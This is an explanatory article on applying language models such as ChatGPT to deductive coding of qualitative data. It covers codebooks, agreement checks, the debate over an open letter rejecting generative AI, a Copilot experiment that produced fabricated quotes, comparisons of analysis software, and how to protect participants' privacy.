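# Using ChatGPT-style tools for deductive coding of qualitative data

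## Deductive coding, and what a language model does in it

Qualitative coding is a way of sorting text by what it means. Researchers read through interviews, open-ended survey answers or documents and attach a short label, called a code, to each passage where a given subject comes up. They can then compare and count the passages that share a code. In deductive coding, researchers choose the codes beforehand and define them in a codebook. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have left the labelling to ChatGPT and similar language models, which generate text in response to written instructions.

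### Segments, codes and the codebook

Felner and Henderson (2022), in *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor*, compare coding to putting sticky notes on a transcript. The stretch of text under each note is the segment, and researchers have to decide how long it should be before they start coding. Felner and Henderson recommend using a complete thought or a full answer to an interview question, because a few words or a single sentence often make no sense alone. Segment length varies a lot in practice. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Assessing the Potential and Limits of Large Language Models in Qualitative Coding*, coded tutoring sessions line by line and had trouble because a line's meaning can depend on where it occurs. For example, "How you doing over there" is a greeting at the start of a lesson but a check on a distracted student in the middle of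 one. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, treated each whole interview with a mathematics teacher as one segment.

In inductive coding, the researcher develops codes from the data while reading. In deductive coding, the researcher applies codes taken from a theory, earlier studies or the interview questions. Most codebooks contain both kinds of code, according to Felner and Henderson. Some traditions, such as reflexive thematic analysis, do not aim for agreement between coders. Language models seem better suited to deductive coding. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports that, across fields and model families, models are consistently more reliable when they apply a fixed codebook than when they have to come up with the categories.

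In a hypothetical study, a team has interviewed patients about outpatient care and divided the transcripts into 5,200 segments, half from urban patients and half from rural patients. The team wants to know how often cost keeps people from getting care, and whether this happens more often to rural patients, so one of its codes is "cost barrier". The codebook entry for this code has the parts that Felner and Henderson recommend.

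| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Code | Cost barrier |
| Definition | The patient put off, skipped or cut short outpatient care because of what it would cost them. |
| Apply when | The cost is a fee, a medicine, travel or lost pay, and the patient's own care suffered for it. |
| Do not apply when | The patient complains about a price but got the care as planned. The obstacle is distance or waiting time, with no mention of money. The patient only imagines what a cost might do. |
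| Example, applies | "I took the tablets every other day until I got paid." |
| Example, does not apply | "Parking there is a rip-off, but I go every month." |

One urban patient in the study says, "They wanted ninety dollars for the follow-up, so I never booked it." The patient mentions a cost and care they went without, and the word "so" links the two. The code applies, and coders would be very unlikely to disagree.

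A rural patient says: "It's two hours each way, and with gas prices like they are I'd have to drop a visit if they wanted me in every month." This segment is harder to code. Travel counts as a cost under the entry, and the patient clearly connects it with missing care, but has not yet missed a visit. When the team was drafting the codebook, one coder applied the code because a cost that affects every appointment is already a barrier. The other did not, because no care had been missed. After discussing it, they decided that the code should record only care that patients had actually lost, and added the last sentence of the "do not apply" row. Under the finished entry, the segment does not get the code.

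Both patients might receive other codes as well. In the outpatient study a segment can carry any number of codes, so the coder decides yes or no for each code separately, and a remark about a fee and a rude receptionist gets two. Other codebooks allow only one code per segment. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) uses both kinds, with BBC news articles that each belonged to one of five topics and tweets by Donald Trump that could carry any of 13 codes at once. Where only one code is allowed, applying a definition correctly can depend on knowing the others. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) describes a codebook on violence in Pakistan that has separate categories for assassinations and for assassinations by drone. A coder who had seen only the first definition could reasonably apply it to a drone strike.

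### Why two people code the same sample

The usual check in deductive work, as Halpin (2024) explains in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, is whether a different researcher with the same codebook and the same data would find the same things. Two people commonly code the same 10 to 25 percent of the data separately, then compare their results. When they disagree a lot, Felner and Henderson suspect the codebook (an unclear definition, a missing code, two codes that overlap) as well as the coders' training. The comparison is also informative about the text. Beresford, Wutich and colleagues (2022), who ran 18 projects with teams of 12 to 54 coders, point out in *Coding Qualitative Data at Scale* that the passages everyone codes alike show the core of a code, and the passages coders disagree on show its edges.

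Two people coding from the same definitions can agree poorly at first. In the tutoring project of Liu and colleagues, two researchers coded the same lines, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.24 for "direct instruction" to 0.87 for "questioning" (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). They then discussed their disagreements until they had a single answer for every line. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Qualitative Methods in Health Services Research* (2026), two coders and an experienced arbiter revised the codebook over several rounds until kappa passed 0.95. After that, the coders split up the work and took 11 transcripts each.

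These discussions also teach new coders, who come to understand a code by hearing how other people thought it through and applied it, as Beresford and colleagues observe of their own trainees. Some of that understanding is never written down. Chew and colleagues note that informal decisions do not always make it into the final codebook. Halpin distinguishes two things that a high agreement figure can mean, either that the people who built the codebook agree with each other or that anyone who picked it up would agree with them. A language model is in the same position as someone who picks up the codebook without having helped build it.

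### From keyword lists to prompts

Chew and colleagues trace the use of computers in this work to 1966 and to programs that searched documents for words from a fixed dictionary. Anyone can check how such a program arrived at a code, but words change their meaning with the setting. One standard dictionary lists "crude" and "cost" as negative, which is wrong for much of an oil company's annual report. A search for "cost" would also miss the urban patient above, who never uses the word. Later researchers trained classifiers, programs that learn to recognise a code from passages that people have already coded. Classifiers fitted the material better, but few projects had enough hand-coded text to train one, especially for rare codes. Topic models need no hand-coded text, since they group documents by the words they share, but researchers can hardly steer them towards a concept they have defined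 themselves. Language models removed the need for training data because researchers could give them the codebook in plain language. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3 in *Supporting Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, and many studies with ChatGPT and its successors followed.

### What goes into the model and what comes out

The prompt is all the text the model receives. For deductive coding, it contains instructions, the codebook or one entry from it, and the segment to be coded. A researcher can paste it into a chat window, but with thousands of segments, a script usually assembles the prompts and sends them one by one. Liu and colleagues used a prompt that was about as simple as possible. It gave the code's name and definition and asked the model to answer 1 if the line was an instance of the code and 0 if it was not. This is called zero-shot prompting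 because the prompt has no worked examples, whereas few-shot prompting includes a handful.

In the outpatient study, the prompt would contain the table above, one patient's words, and a request for a 1 or a 0 with a one-sentence reason. For the rural patient, a good response would be a 0, with the reason that she expects to drop a visit under certain conditions but has not dropped one. The script stores the answer and moves on to the next segment. After 5,200 rounds, the team has a column of ones and zeros and a column of reasons.

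The model returns ordinary generated text, and the script has to find the code in it. Halterman and Keith gave a small model, Mistral-7B, their codebook of 12 kinds of political violence and a news item about a schoolboys' demonstration, and told it to write only the label. It wrote a valid label, then an explanation and a note, and broke off mid-sentence. Their script took the first valid label it found. In the tutoring study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo occasionally responded to a garbled line by asking for the line to code, and they counted those responses as errors. Extracting the code is easier than it was. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, asked a larger open model for a label and a two-sentence reason in a fixed format, and their software could read the output for every document.

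The model's reason for choosing a code, or rationale, helps whoever reviews the codes. For instance, it can show that the model applied the wrong part of a definition. Chew and colleagues ask for a rationale with every code but treat it only as an aid to the reviewer, because it is not well understood how far rationales reflect the way the model reached its decision.

None of this trains the model on the project's data. In the usual set-up, each prompt starts from the same point, so the code for segment 5,000 doesn't depend on the previous 4,999 unless the researchers include some of them in the prompt. Liu and colleagues included the three preceding lines as context in one version of their study. A person who had coded 4,999 segments would have changed along the way, improving with practice or getting worse with fatigue. When the model makes mistakes, researchers normally change the prompt.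 Tang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's scores on a few interviews with scores that two experts had agreed on, then clarified the rules and adjusted the examples where the scores differed, without changing the model itself. Researchers can also train a model further on hand-coded examples. Halterman and Keith got much better results from their small models that way, but it requires a large amount of hand-coded text again.

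People still have to code some segments so that the team can check the model's ones and zeros. In the outpatient study, they code 200 segments, 100 picked at random from each group of patients, and the team compares their codes with the model's. At a minute per segment, applying a single code to 200 segments takes each coder a little over three hours, compared with about 87 hours for all 5,200.

### What the codebook leaves unsaid

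Tai and Li give an example of how much a codebook can leave out. A researcher had written one for sorting politicians' statements about European Union summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached about 0.43. Other differences between the two teams may have contributed, but the most likely explanation is that many of the coding rules were missing from the codebook. When a model does the coding, the codebook has to contain whatever expertise the annotators used to supply, a point that *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) makes about large annotation projects generally.

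Another way to compare people with models is to have the people code without discussing hard cases. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, did this with texts from 14 political science studies, which they coded themselves and had 13 models code from the same instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the three human coders about as well as the three agreed with each other. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose both among the people and between people and models. The three were doctoral students in political science and not specialists in all 14 subjects, so the study compares models with careful outsiders. It is weaker evidence of how a model would compare with a team that had spent weeks arguing over its definitions. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent human advantage in coding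 comes from having information that a team can write down.

It is less clear how much a written definition helps. Halpin warns that human coders fall back on their own background when a definition is vague. A model can similarly fall back on the general idea of a concept that it acquired in training. Halterman and Keith give the example of "protest": one well-known project counts rallies in support of a politician as protests and another excludes them, so a model that uses the everyday sense of the word will be wrong for at least one of the two. Even a full definition in the prompt often doesn't fix this. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reports tests of nine models on five collections of toxic and harmless comments, in which most of the mistakes made without examples persisted after the researchers supplied a matching definition and worked examples.

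Both problems could arise with "cost barrier". Suppose the two coders had settled the rural patient's case between themselves and never added the sentence about imagined costs. The model would then have had only the definition, and might have coded an imagined cost as an experienced one. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* lists this confusion of hypothetical with experienced events among the errors found in earlier audits of deductive coding. The model might also associate cost barriers mostly with bills and insurance, and so miss mentions of fuel and lost pay even though the codebook entry includes them. If it is mostly rural patients who describe cost this way, the missed cases would be concentrated among them and would bias the comparison the study was designed to make.

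## Deciding whether a study suits automated coding

When a team says that a model missed a cost barrier described by a rural patient, it assumes that the "cost barrier" code either applies to her words or doesn't. Many qualitative researchers would not accept that assumption for their own work, so a team needs to decide what it wants from its codes before evaluating how well a model assigns them.

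### What each tradition asks of a code

Thematic analysis is a family of methods for finding or building themes in interviews and other texts. *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) sorts these methods into three groups, which differ in how they view the person doing the coding.

In coding-reliability approaches, any trained coder should assign the same label, and a coder's personal slant is a bias to limit. The outpatient study uses this approach, so its coders treated their disagreement over the rural patient as a gap in the codebook.

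Braun and Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, which treats the researcher's own perspective as a resource. The researcher builds an interpretation through repeated reading, and the themes exist only at the end. One researcher reading a patient's interview might see a problem of money and distance, while another sees someone preparing to be blamed for not turning up. Neither has made a mistake, and a kappa between them wouldn't measure anything either cares about. Braun and Clarke give the example of McGrath and colleagues' study of a health programme in Irish Men's Sheds, which are community workshops for men. Cost came up as a barrier, but the researchers mentioned it only briefly, within a theme called "creating the right environment", about what helped the men take part. They called it "illogical" to demonstrate coding reliability in such an analysis.

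Codebook approaches fall in between. The best known is framework analysis, which came out of applied policy research and is popular in health research. Researchers sort the material under headings that they mostly know in advance, then read everything under each heading to work out what people said. They don't usually treat coding accuracy as the main test of quality, but most would move a remark about parking that had been filed under "staff attitudes". The sorting can therefore be checked for accuracy, but there is no right answer against which to score the interpretation that follows.

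To decide whether a study suits automated coding, a team can ask what it would do if a competent colleague labelled a segment differently. If it would look for the error, it is doing the kind of coding that a model can get right or wrong. This question is more useful than checking whether the study plan says "deductive", because reflexive researchers also use that word, to mean reading the data through a theory, with no list of labels to assign. The name of the method is not much more reliable. Braun and Clarke reviewed 31 papers in one health journal that cited their work, and found many that reported coder agreement or other checks foreign to the reflexive approach. Framework analysis looked like a better fit for several of them. In *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?*, Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen (2026) add that researchers in their own field, software engineering, often do not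 state their philosophical position and sometimes do not know it.

Researchers who test language models often skip this question and report agreement with human coders as proof that a model can do reflexive thematic analysis. Nguyen-Trung and Friese (2026) object that this applies a measure from one tradition to work from another, according to the summary in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)* (Glessmer, 2026). Karhu and colleagues agree, and consider a model acceptable as an additional coder only where agreement is a goal. They also suggest that several models could replace the human coders if the models agree well enough with one another. That seems to go too far, because models that all overlook fuel costs will agree with one another and still miss the same patients.

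### The open letter and its scope

The best-known case against using these tools concerns the reflexive tradition. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun, Clarke, Lupton and Fine, 2025) is an open letter backed by 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. *Qualitative Inquiry* put it online in December 2025.

The signatories conclude that generative AI is inappropriate in every phase of reflexive analysis, including the initial coding. They give three reasons: language models predict text statistically and so cannot make meaning; qualitative research should remain a human practice, done by people with and about other people; and the technology harms the environment and exploits workers in the Global South. In a passage quoted in Glessmer's *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (2026), they say the third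 reason is more ethical than methodological but connected with the other two.

The letter's title and abstract limit its rejection to reflexive approaches, so it does not cover a team with a fixed codebook and a target for kappa. This limit is not entirely clear, though, because the letter's second ground refers to qualitative research in general, as De Paoli (2025) points out in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) do reject generative AI for all qualitative coding, partly because researchers cannot see how the models work.

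Even if the letter was not written for deductive coding, its objections might still apply there, though the one about meaning mostly doesn't. A model that codes for "cost barrier" does not have to create meaning, because the team has already decided what counts. It only has to return the label that trained coders would give, and the team can compare labels without settling whether the model understands "so I never booked it". The objection has more force before labelling, when someone has to decide that lost care should be recorded, and afterwards, when someone has to interpret a gap between urban and rural patients, but in deductive coding people still do both of these tasks.

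The argument that research should stay human carries little weight as a principle in coding-reliability work, which already tries to make coders interchangeable. But coding by hand also teaches researchers what is in their data. *Scaling hermeneutics* (Dunivin, 2025) recommends coding with language models but acknowledges that researchers lose this familiarity, along with the discussions in which coders settle their disagreements. In the outpatient study, someone who reads every transcript may notice that patients keep mentioning a carer who can't get time off work, even though the codebook has no code for it. A model that returns only 1 or 0 for cost will not reveal this. The team can recover part of the loss by developing the codebook by hand and reading a good number of segments later.

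The harms to workers and the environment apply to deductive coding as much as to reflexive analysis, and a kappa of 0.9 does not reduce them. Researchers disagree about how much responsibility an individual project bears, and Karhu and colleagues cite the view that the harms must be addressed mainly through regulation. A team that considers these harms decisive has sufficient reason to code by hand.

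### The replies

Four replies appeared in the same journal between February and June 2026. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes a categorical rejection. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's concerns about meaning, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm but denies that they rule out every use. Greenhalgh would rather ask who holds epistemic authority (who decides what counts as a finding) and distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, compare the models to the software that qualitative researchers already use to organise their codes, and accept the models as support under a researcher's close control. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object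 that "generative AI" lumps together many different models, some of which researchers can run and configure themselves. They suggest using the models to find alternative readings and cases that contradict an interpretation.

These replies defend AI as an aid to a researcher who is still interpreting, so it would be a mistake to cite them as endorsements of automated coding. Nguyen-Trung and Friese want to give up segment-by-segment coding when working with a model. They think coding was a way to work around the limits of human memory, and that a researcher can now question the model about the data instead. This approach produces a conversation and some passages to check, but no binary codes to count.

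Parts of the replies do apply to deductive coding. In the outpatient study, people keep epistemic authority, in Greenhalgh's sense, as long as they can use their codebook and their own codes to overrule the model. They give it up if they accept 5,200 labels unchecked. The close control that Friese and colleagues ask for is harder to arrange, since no one can supervise 5,200 decisions one at a time. The team has to exercise it through the wording of the codebook and by checking samples. In the preprint of their note, Ibrahim and colleagues also call for documented prompts and for validation on material held back from development. Such validation seems to suit deductive coding better than the research they had in mind, because it normally needs a right answer to test against.

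Following Alan Turing, De Paoli asks whether a person working with a model can produce results close enough to those of a human analyst, rather than whether a machine can really do qualitative analysis. This is the right question for a study with a fixed codebook, where the aim is to code as another analyst would, and the answer will vary from code to code. Reflexive researchers can reply that they never aimed for close agreement with another analyst.

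Some of the evidence in the press debate is also relevant to a team with a codebook. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) cites a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions in which AI and expert analysts agreed 96 percent of the time on pupils' reasoning. A raw percentage can look high simply because a code is rare, however. Human codes can also be at fault, as in one disagreement where the analysts decided that they had been wrong not to count a child's anecdote as evidence for an argument. Goh runs a company that sells AI analysis, and high agreement does not rebut a letter from people who reject agreement as a standard.

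### What happened when Copilot did the whole analysis

Three months before the letter, Jowsey and a different team had published an experiment in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025). They searched for health studies from before 2022 with both a published thematic analysis and published data, and found five. In September 2024 they uploaded each dataset to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant that their university and the UK Data Service had approved for this use, and compared its analysis with the published one.

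The team used a single prompt to instruct Copilot to familiarise itself with the data, generate codes and apply them throughout, group them into four to eight themes, refine and describe the themes, check their accuracy and document the process. Copilot also had to report how many participants supported each theme and supply quotes, all within 800 words. The team ran the prompt three times per dataset and assessed the first output. Each run took between one and about two minutes.

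The results were poor. Copilot took most of its themes and quotes from the first two or three pages, although some datasets ran to more than 150 pages. It never reported how many participants supported a theme. The researchers searched the data for every quote Copilot gave, first whole and then in fragments, and counted a quote as fabricated if they found nothing like it.

| Quotes, average share across the five datasets | Published articles | Copilot |
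|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.1% | 36.0% |
| Some words changed, same message | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Fabricated | 14.8% | 57.5% |

The figure for fabrication in the published articles is probably too high. One study released only 15 of its 54 interviews, so many of the quotes in its article may come from the other 39. Copilot's figure is an average of rates that varied widely between datasets, and it fabricated no quotes for one of them. The comparison was less one-sided on themes. Copilot's themes overlapped little with those of two studies that analysed how language reflects its social setting, which the prompt had not asked Copilot to do. The overlap with the other three studies was reasonable. For example, in a study of Indian health workers and peer educators, three of Copilot's five themes matched three of the researchers' five.

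In Glessmer's summary, Nguyen-Trung and Friese blame the prompt, which they say was "never technically feasible". They argue that it included an instruction to note recurring ideas when Copilot had nowhere to keep notes for later steps, and that it set a limit of eight themes with no rule for choosing among ten. They have a stake in the matter because Friese represents a company that develops AI tools for qualitative analysis, but De Paoli makes much the same criticism. He objects that Jowsey and colleagues gave the model all the interviews and all the steps at once, and did not revise the prompt after seeing the output. The team acknowledges part of this. They had piloted the wording, but they used no worked examples or follow-up prompts, and they note that either might have improved the output.

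De Paoli also repeated the analysis for one dataset, interviews with 12 parents who had traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners who worked with such parents. Copilot had produced eight themes, all about the parents, and eight quotes, seven fabricated and one altered. De Paoli gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and used separate prompts to merge the codes and group them into themes. He obtained eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners. He checked 21 of the 273 quotes and found all of them in the data, four with words left out.

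This shows that the failure was avoidable, at least for that dataset, but not how much of it was due to the prompt, because De Paoli also used a different model, through a different interface, more than a year later. Also, 21 quotes are too few to rule out occasional fabrication. If he picked them at random, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of finding no fabricated quotes even if 13 percent of all the quotes were fabricated.

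Neither experiment tested deductive coding, since in both the model had to come up with the codes. The two most alarming failures are very unlikely in the outpatient study. Its script sends one segment per prompt, so the model cannot stop reading after page three of a long file. The script also attaches each 1 or 0 to the patient's original words, so nobody relies on the model for quotes, although a rationale could still misquote the patient. The model could still assign the wrong label, but the Copilot experiment provides little evidence about that risk. It is, however, a good warning against uploading all the transcripts to a chat window and asking for every cost barrier, because that repeats the design that failed.

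### Criteria for a particular study

Whether a study suits automated coding depends first on what the codes are for. Automated coding suits a team that wants to count or compare and can say in advance what would make a label wrong. It can also help in framework analysis, where the labels mainly bring passages together for someone to read. In that case, the team should prefer a prompt that includes too much, because a reader can dismiss a false positive in a few seconds but may never see a missed passage. If coding is a stage in the researcher's own thinking, automating it removes the thinking that the coding was meant to produce.

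The number of segments also matters. Dunivin advises against automated coding for small datasets, such as interviews, because coding them entirely by hand is probably just as efficient. This advice is based on experience, without timings, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a study has 12 interviews of 30 segments each, and coding takes a minute per segment. One person can apply a code to all 360 segments in six hours, and a second coder who checks a quarter of them adds an hour and a half. With a model, two people still have to code a validation sample. If that is 200 segments, they spend a combined six hours and 40 minutes, not counting the time needed to write a prompt. In the outpatient study, the same validation work compares with about 87 hours of coding by hand. It makes no difference to this comparison whether the segments come from interviews. A smaller project may also justify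 the effort if the team will reuse the prompt, for instance on a survey that asks patients the same open question every year.

The meaning of a segment sometimes depends on what surrounds it. "After that I stopped going" describes a cost barrier if the previous answer was about a bill, but something else if it was about a rude doctor. A team can find out how common this is by giving 50 isolated segments to a colleague who knows the codebook but hasn't read the transcripts. If the colleague keeps asking what came before, the segments are too short or the prompt needs to include the preceding lines. Longer segments won't help when the meaning lies in a tone of voice or in what a patient avoids saying. *Evaluating Microsoft Copilot in Qualitative Health Research* (Lund-Tonnesen, Lauridsen and Rosenberg, 2025) compared Copilot with a manual analysis of six interviews and found it accurate for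 what people said outright but limited in interpreting underlying meaning. That is a small test of one tool, but it is a reason to be more skeptical from the start about automating codes that depend on implied meaning.

Finally, the team needs people who know the subject well enough that their codes for a validation sample deserve more trust than the model's. A team cannot check the model's labels if, for example, the interviews are in a language none of its members reads. Rare codes are also hard to validate. If only 3 percent of segments mention a cost barrier, a random sample of 200 will contain about six such segments, too few to show how many the model misses. Dunivin's project dropped three codes because too few passages fitted them for reliable coding. Someone also has to write the script that sends the prompts, which according to Dunivin takes moderate programming skill, and qualitative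 researchers without it could team up with students who want research experience.

Within one study, some codes can pass these tests while others fail. In the outpatient study, "cost barrier" is a reasonable candidate for automated coding, since patients usually say outright what they paid and what care they went without. A code for feeling looked down on by staff would be a poor candidate if patients mostly convey this through sarcasm or by changing the subject. The team could have a model apply the first code and apply the second by hand, perhaps to a smaller sample of transcripts.

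## Choosing the tool and protecting participants' data

Once the outpatient team has decided that a model should apply the code "cost barrier", it has to choose how to give the model 5,200 segments. It can paste them into a chat window, send them with a script through an API (the interface through which one program uses another), use the AI functions in qualitative analysis software, or run a model on its own computers. The choice affects how much of the procedure the team controls and who receives the patients' words.

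### What the researcher can set, see and save

| | Chat window | Script and API | AI functions in analysis software | Local model with a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A menu choice, which the service may change | An exact name in the script | Usually the maker's choice | A file that the team keeps |
| Full prompt | Partly hidden | Visible and easy to save | Only the researcher's own part | Visible and easy to save |
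| Randomness | Usually no setting | A setting, on models that accept one | Usually no setting | A setting |
| Splitting of long documents | Up to the service, unless the user pastes in segments | Up to the team | Up to the software, in most functions | Up to the team |
| Earlier messages | Influence later answers in the same chat | Matter only if the script sends them again | Influence later answers in chat functions | Matter only if the script sends them again |

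A chat window needs no setup, so it is useful for trying a draft codebook entry on a dozen segments. It is poorly suited to coding thousands, because the code for one segment can depend on earlier segments and on anything else the researcher has typed in the chat. The model can also change partway through. Wheeler (2026) reports in *Technological reflexivity in practice* that she paid for ChatGPT and chose GPT-4.5, but it repeatedly reverted to GPT-4o, often mid-session and without warning. She started again with the more stable version.

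With a script, the team can keep a copy of everything it sends and receives. *Integrating Large Language Models into Qualitative Methods in Health Services Research* shows how many decisions a script leaves to the researchers. The study's software compared the meaning of neighbouring paragraphs and started a new chunk where the topic changed, but kept each interview question with its answer. The script then sent GPT-4 one chunk at a time, with the previous chunk for context, and stored each code with a reason and a certainty rating. Anyone with the script can question these choices. The software maker Provalis Research points out that a ChatGPT or Claude subscription does not necessarily include API access, so the team may need to pay for it separately.

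Analysis software lets the team avoid programming, but not every product with an "AI coding" button can apply a codebook. MAXQDA comes closest. In the procedure that MAXQDA's *AI Coding* describes, the researcher picks a code and attaches a memo that defines it and gives rules for when to apply it and when not to. The software searches for one code per run and saves a reason with each passage it finds. The outpatient team could paste in its codebook entry almost unchanged, but the coded passages would not be the team's own 5,200 segments, because the software chooses where each passage begins and ends.

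In its section on segments and survey responses, MAXQDA's *AI Coding* describes a second function that solves this problem. It suggests codes for segments that already have a code, so the team could first give every segment a placeholder code. According to MAXQDA, the function handles up to five codes at once in the free version and 20 in the paid one, and the researcher approves the suggestions individually or all together.

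It is harder to find out which model did the coding. MAXQDA's *Third-Party Providers and Subprocessors* lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, which each offer many models, but names no model. Updates can bring in a new model, usually in older versions of the program too, so a team can't count on keeping the same model by not upgrading.

ATLAS.ti's *Intentional AI Coding* describes a guided function in which the researcher enters a research question, edits the more specific questions that the software generates from it, and receives codes made from the model's answers. The function ignores codes already in the project, so if the team asked whether patients went without care because of cost, it might get back "skipped follow-up" and "rationed tablets" instead of one code applied consistently. The function also skips very short paragraphs and removes any paragraph that occurs more than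 once, treating it as an interview question or a speaker's name. That makes sense for transcripts, but if 30 patients answered "too expensive" in a survey, it could delete all 30 answers.

NVivo's assistant is also built mainly for work other than deductive coding. It summarizes text and suggests subcodes for material under an existing code, according to Lumivero's *About the AI Assistant in NVivo 15*. Researchers can choose whether the assistant only suggests codes or also applies them (Lumivero, 2024). As of September 2025, it did not process survey answers in spreadsheet form, according to Georgia State University Library.

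A local model is one that the team downloads and runs on its own hardware, which it can do with free programs such as LM Studio. Wageningen University & Research's *LM Studio* rates the technical difficulty as low but warns that local models are typically slower and lower in quality than commercial ones. Part of the loss in quality comes from compressing the model to fit on an ordinary computer. Researchers no longer have to give up analysis software to use a local model. With a paid AI licence, MAXQDA can use a model on the researcher's computer or the university's server, and DATS's *The LLM Assistant* describes a research tool that relies entirely on locally hosted models.

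For applying a fixed codebook to thousands of segments, a script is the best choice if someone on the team can write one, whether or not the model runs locally. MAXQDA is a reasonable second choice. As with a script, the team can test the codes it assigns against human ones, even without seeing the full prompt.

### One survey, three tools

Wheeler, a sociologist at the University of Essex, used MAXQDA, NVivo and ChatGPT to analyse one set of survey answers. More than 1,300 people aged 8 to 25 had completed four sentences about Alex, an imaginary person of their own age living in 2050, giving over 5,000 short answers. She did reflexive thematic analysis, so she had no fixed codebook and did not measure accuracy. She also used a different method for each question and is a professional MAXQDA trainer, so the study is a poor basis for ranking the products. It is more useful as a record of how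 each one affected her analysis.

MAXQDA stores each respondent's answers as a separate document and can sort answers by length. Wheeler read the longer answers first, developed her codes by hand and could return to everything one person had written. NVivo kept the answers in a spreadsheet, which led her to read question by question. She coded a tenth of the answers about Alex's worries herself and had NVivo's older pattern-matching function extend her codes to the rest. She used NVivo's generative AI for the answers about what Alex needs to know how to do, and it produced categories such as "Energy Management" and "Survival Skills". These categories reflected the content, but she did not feel invested in them.

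ChatGPT gave her codes and answers side by side, and its groupings made her think harder about the range of emotions in the answers. But it suggested a code for describing people of the past as odd or outdated and still left "they must have been so bored" uncoded. When she asked it to sort 50 respondents into types, it put several under "Burdened Fixer", someone who must repair the damage left by earlier generations. One was a 16-year-old who feared never seeing rainforests or tigers. Another was a 12-year-old who imagined a hovering bed and robot demons, and thought Alex would need to "fight for his life and repair". ChatGPT may have put him there just because of the word "repair".

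The only direct comparison involved an older function that looks for emotional language. NVivo found emotional language in 250 of the answers about Alex's worries, and MAXQDA found it in 763. So functions that seem the same in two products can return very different counts.

NVivo's generative coding also covered only some of the answers, with no explanation. This is the study's most worrying result for a team that wants to count codes. If the software marks only the passages where a code applies, an unmarked passage could mean that the code didn't fit or that the model never received the text. A script that requires a 1 or a 0 for every segment lets the team detect gaps by checking that all 5,200 values came back.

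### What researchers use, and what worries them

For *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* (2025), Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers in summer 2024. Sixteen were PhD students, and almost all worked at North American universities. Fourteen were exploring language models for collecting or analysing data, and ChatGPT was the tool they mentioned most. Several who had tried it for coding found the codes too general. The most advanced user was looking for specific kinds of gender-based harassment among millions of Reddit comments. This researcher defined 16 or 18 categories, had a model make a first pass, and then analysed the results by hand.

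Twenty people recruited partly through personal networks can't show how common such use is. Schroeder and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 81 percent of researchers use language models for research. That figure covers researchers in general and any research task, so the share who use the models to code qualitative data is probably much lower.

The researchers interviewed were most concerned about their participants' privacy. Those who studied undocumented immigrants, political exiles and people with disabilities felt strongly that this data should not go into the models then readily available. One feared that participants would stop trusting a researcher who had entered their words into a model. Others were unsure whether the software they already used included a model, and one team did not use MAXQDA's AI functions because it could not confirm that its data agreement allowed them.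 Several people thought it unethical to share participants' data with ChatGPT but did not mention local models, which would have addressed part of their objection.

### Before any transcript leaves the computer

The team should first check what it promised participants. If the consent form said that only the research team would see the interviews, sending them to an outside company breaks that promise, however good the company's security is. Older forms rarely mention language models, and a general line about "secure storage" doesn't establish that the team may use one. The team then has to ask its ethics board whether the wording is broad enough, go back to the participants for consent, or keep the data in-house. Wheeler's project had ethical approval from October 2023, and she had it updated in August 2025 to cover generative AI. A team planning a new study can avoid the problem by telling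 participants what kind of service will process their words and letting them refuse.

Next, the team removes identifying details. Software finds names, phone numbers and addresses fairly well, but other details in an interview can also identify people. A patient might say, "I drive the school bus up here, and since the fire at the mill I've needed the burns clinic every month." Many local people would know who said this, even without a name. One of Schroeder and colleagues' interviewees removed product names from quotations before pasting them into ChatGPT, but that would not protect this patient. The team could write "I drive for work, and since an accident I've needed a specialist clinic every month", which still allows a coder to judge whether cost kept the patient away. Someone has to read the segments to make these changes, which takes time. Using a cloud model instead would defeat the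 purpose, because it would receive the original text.

A script can reduce the risk further by sending each segment under a random number instead of the patient's ID, so that the provider can't easily put an interview back together. Sending the previous lines for context weakens this protection, so the team should add context only for codes that need it.

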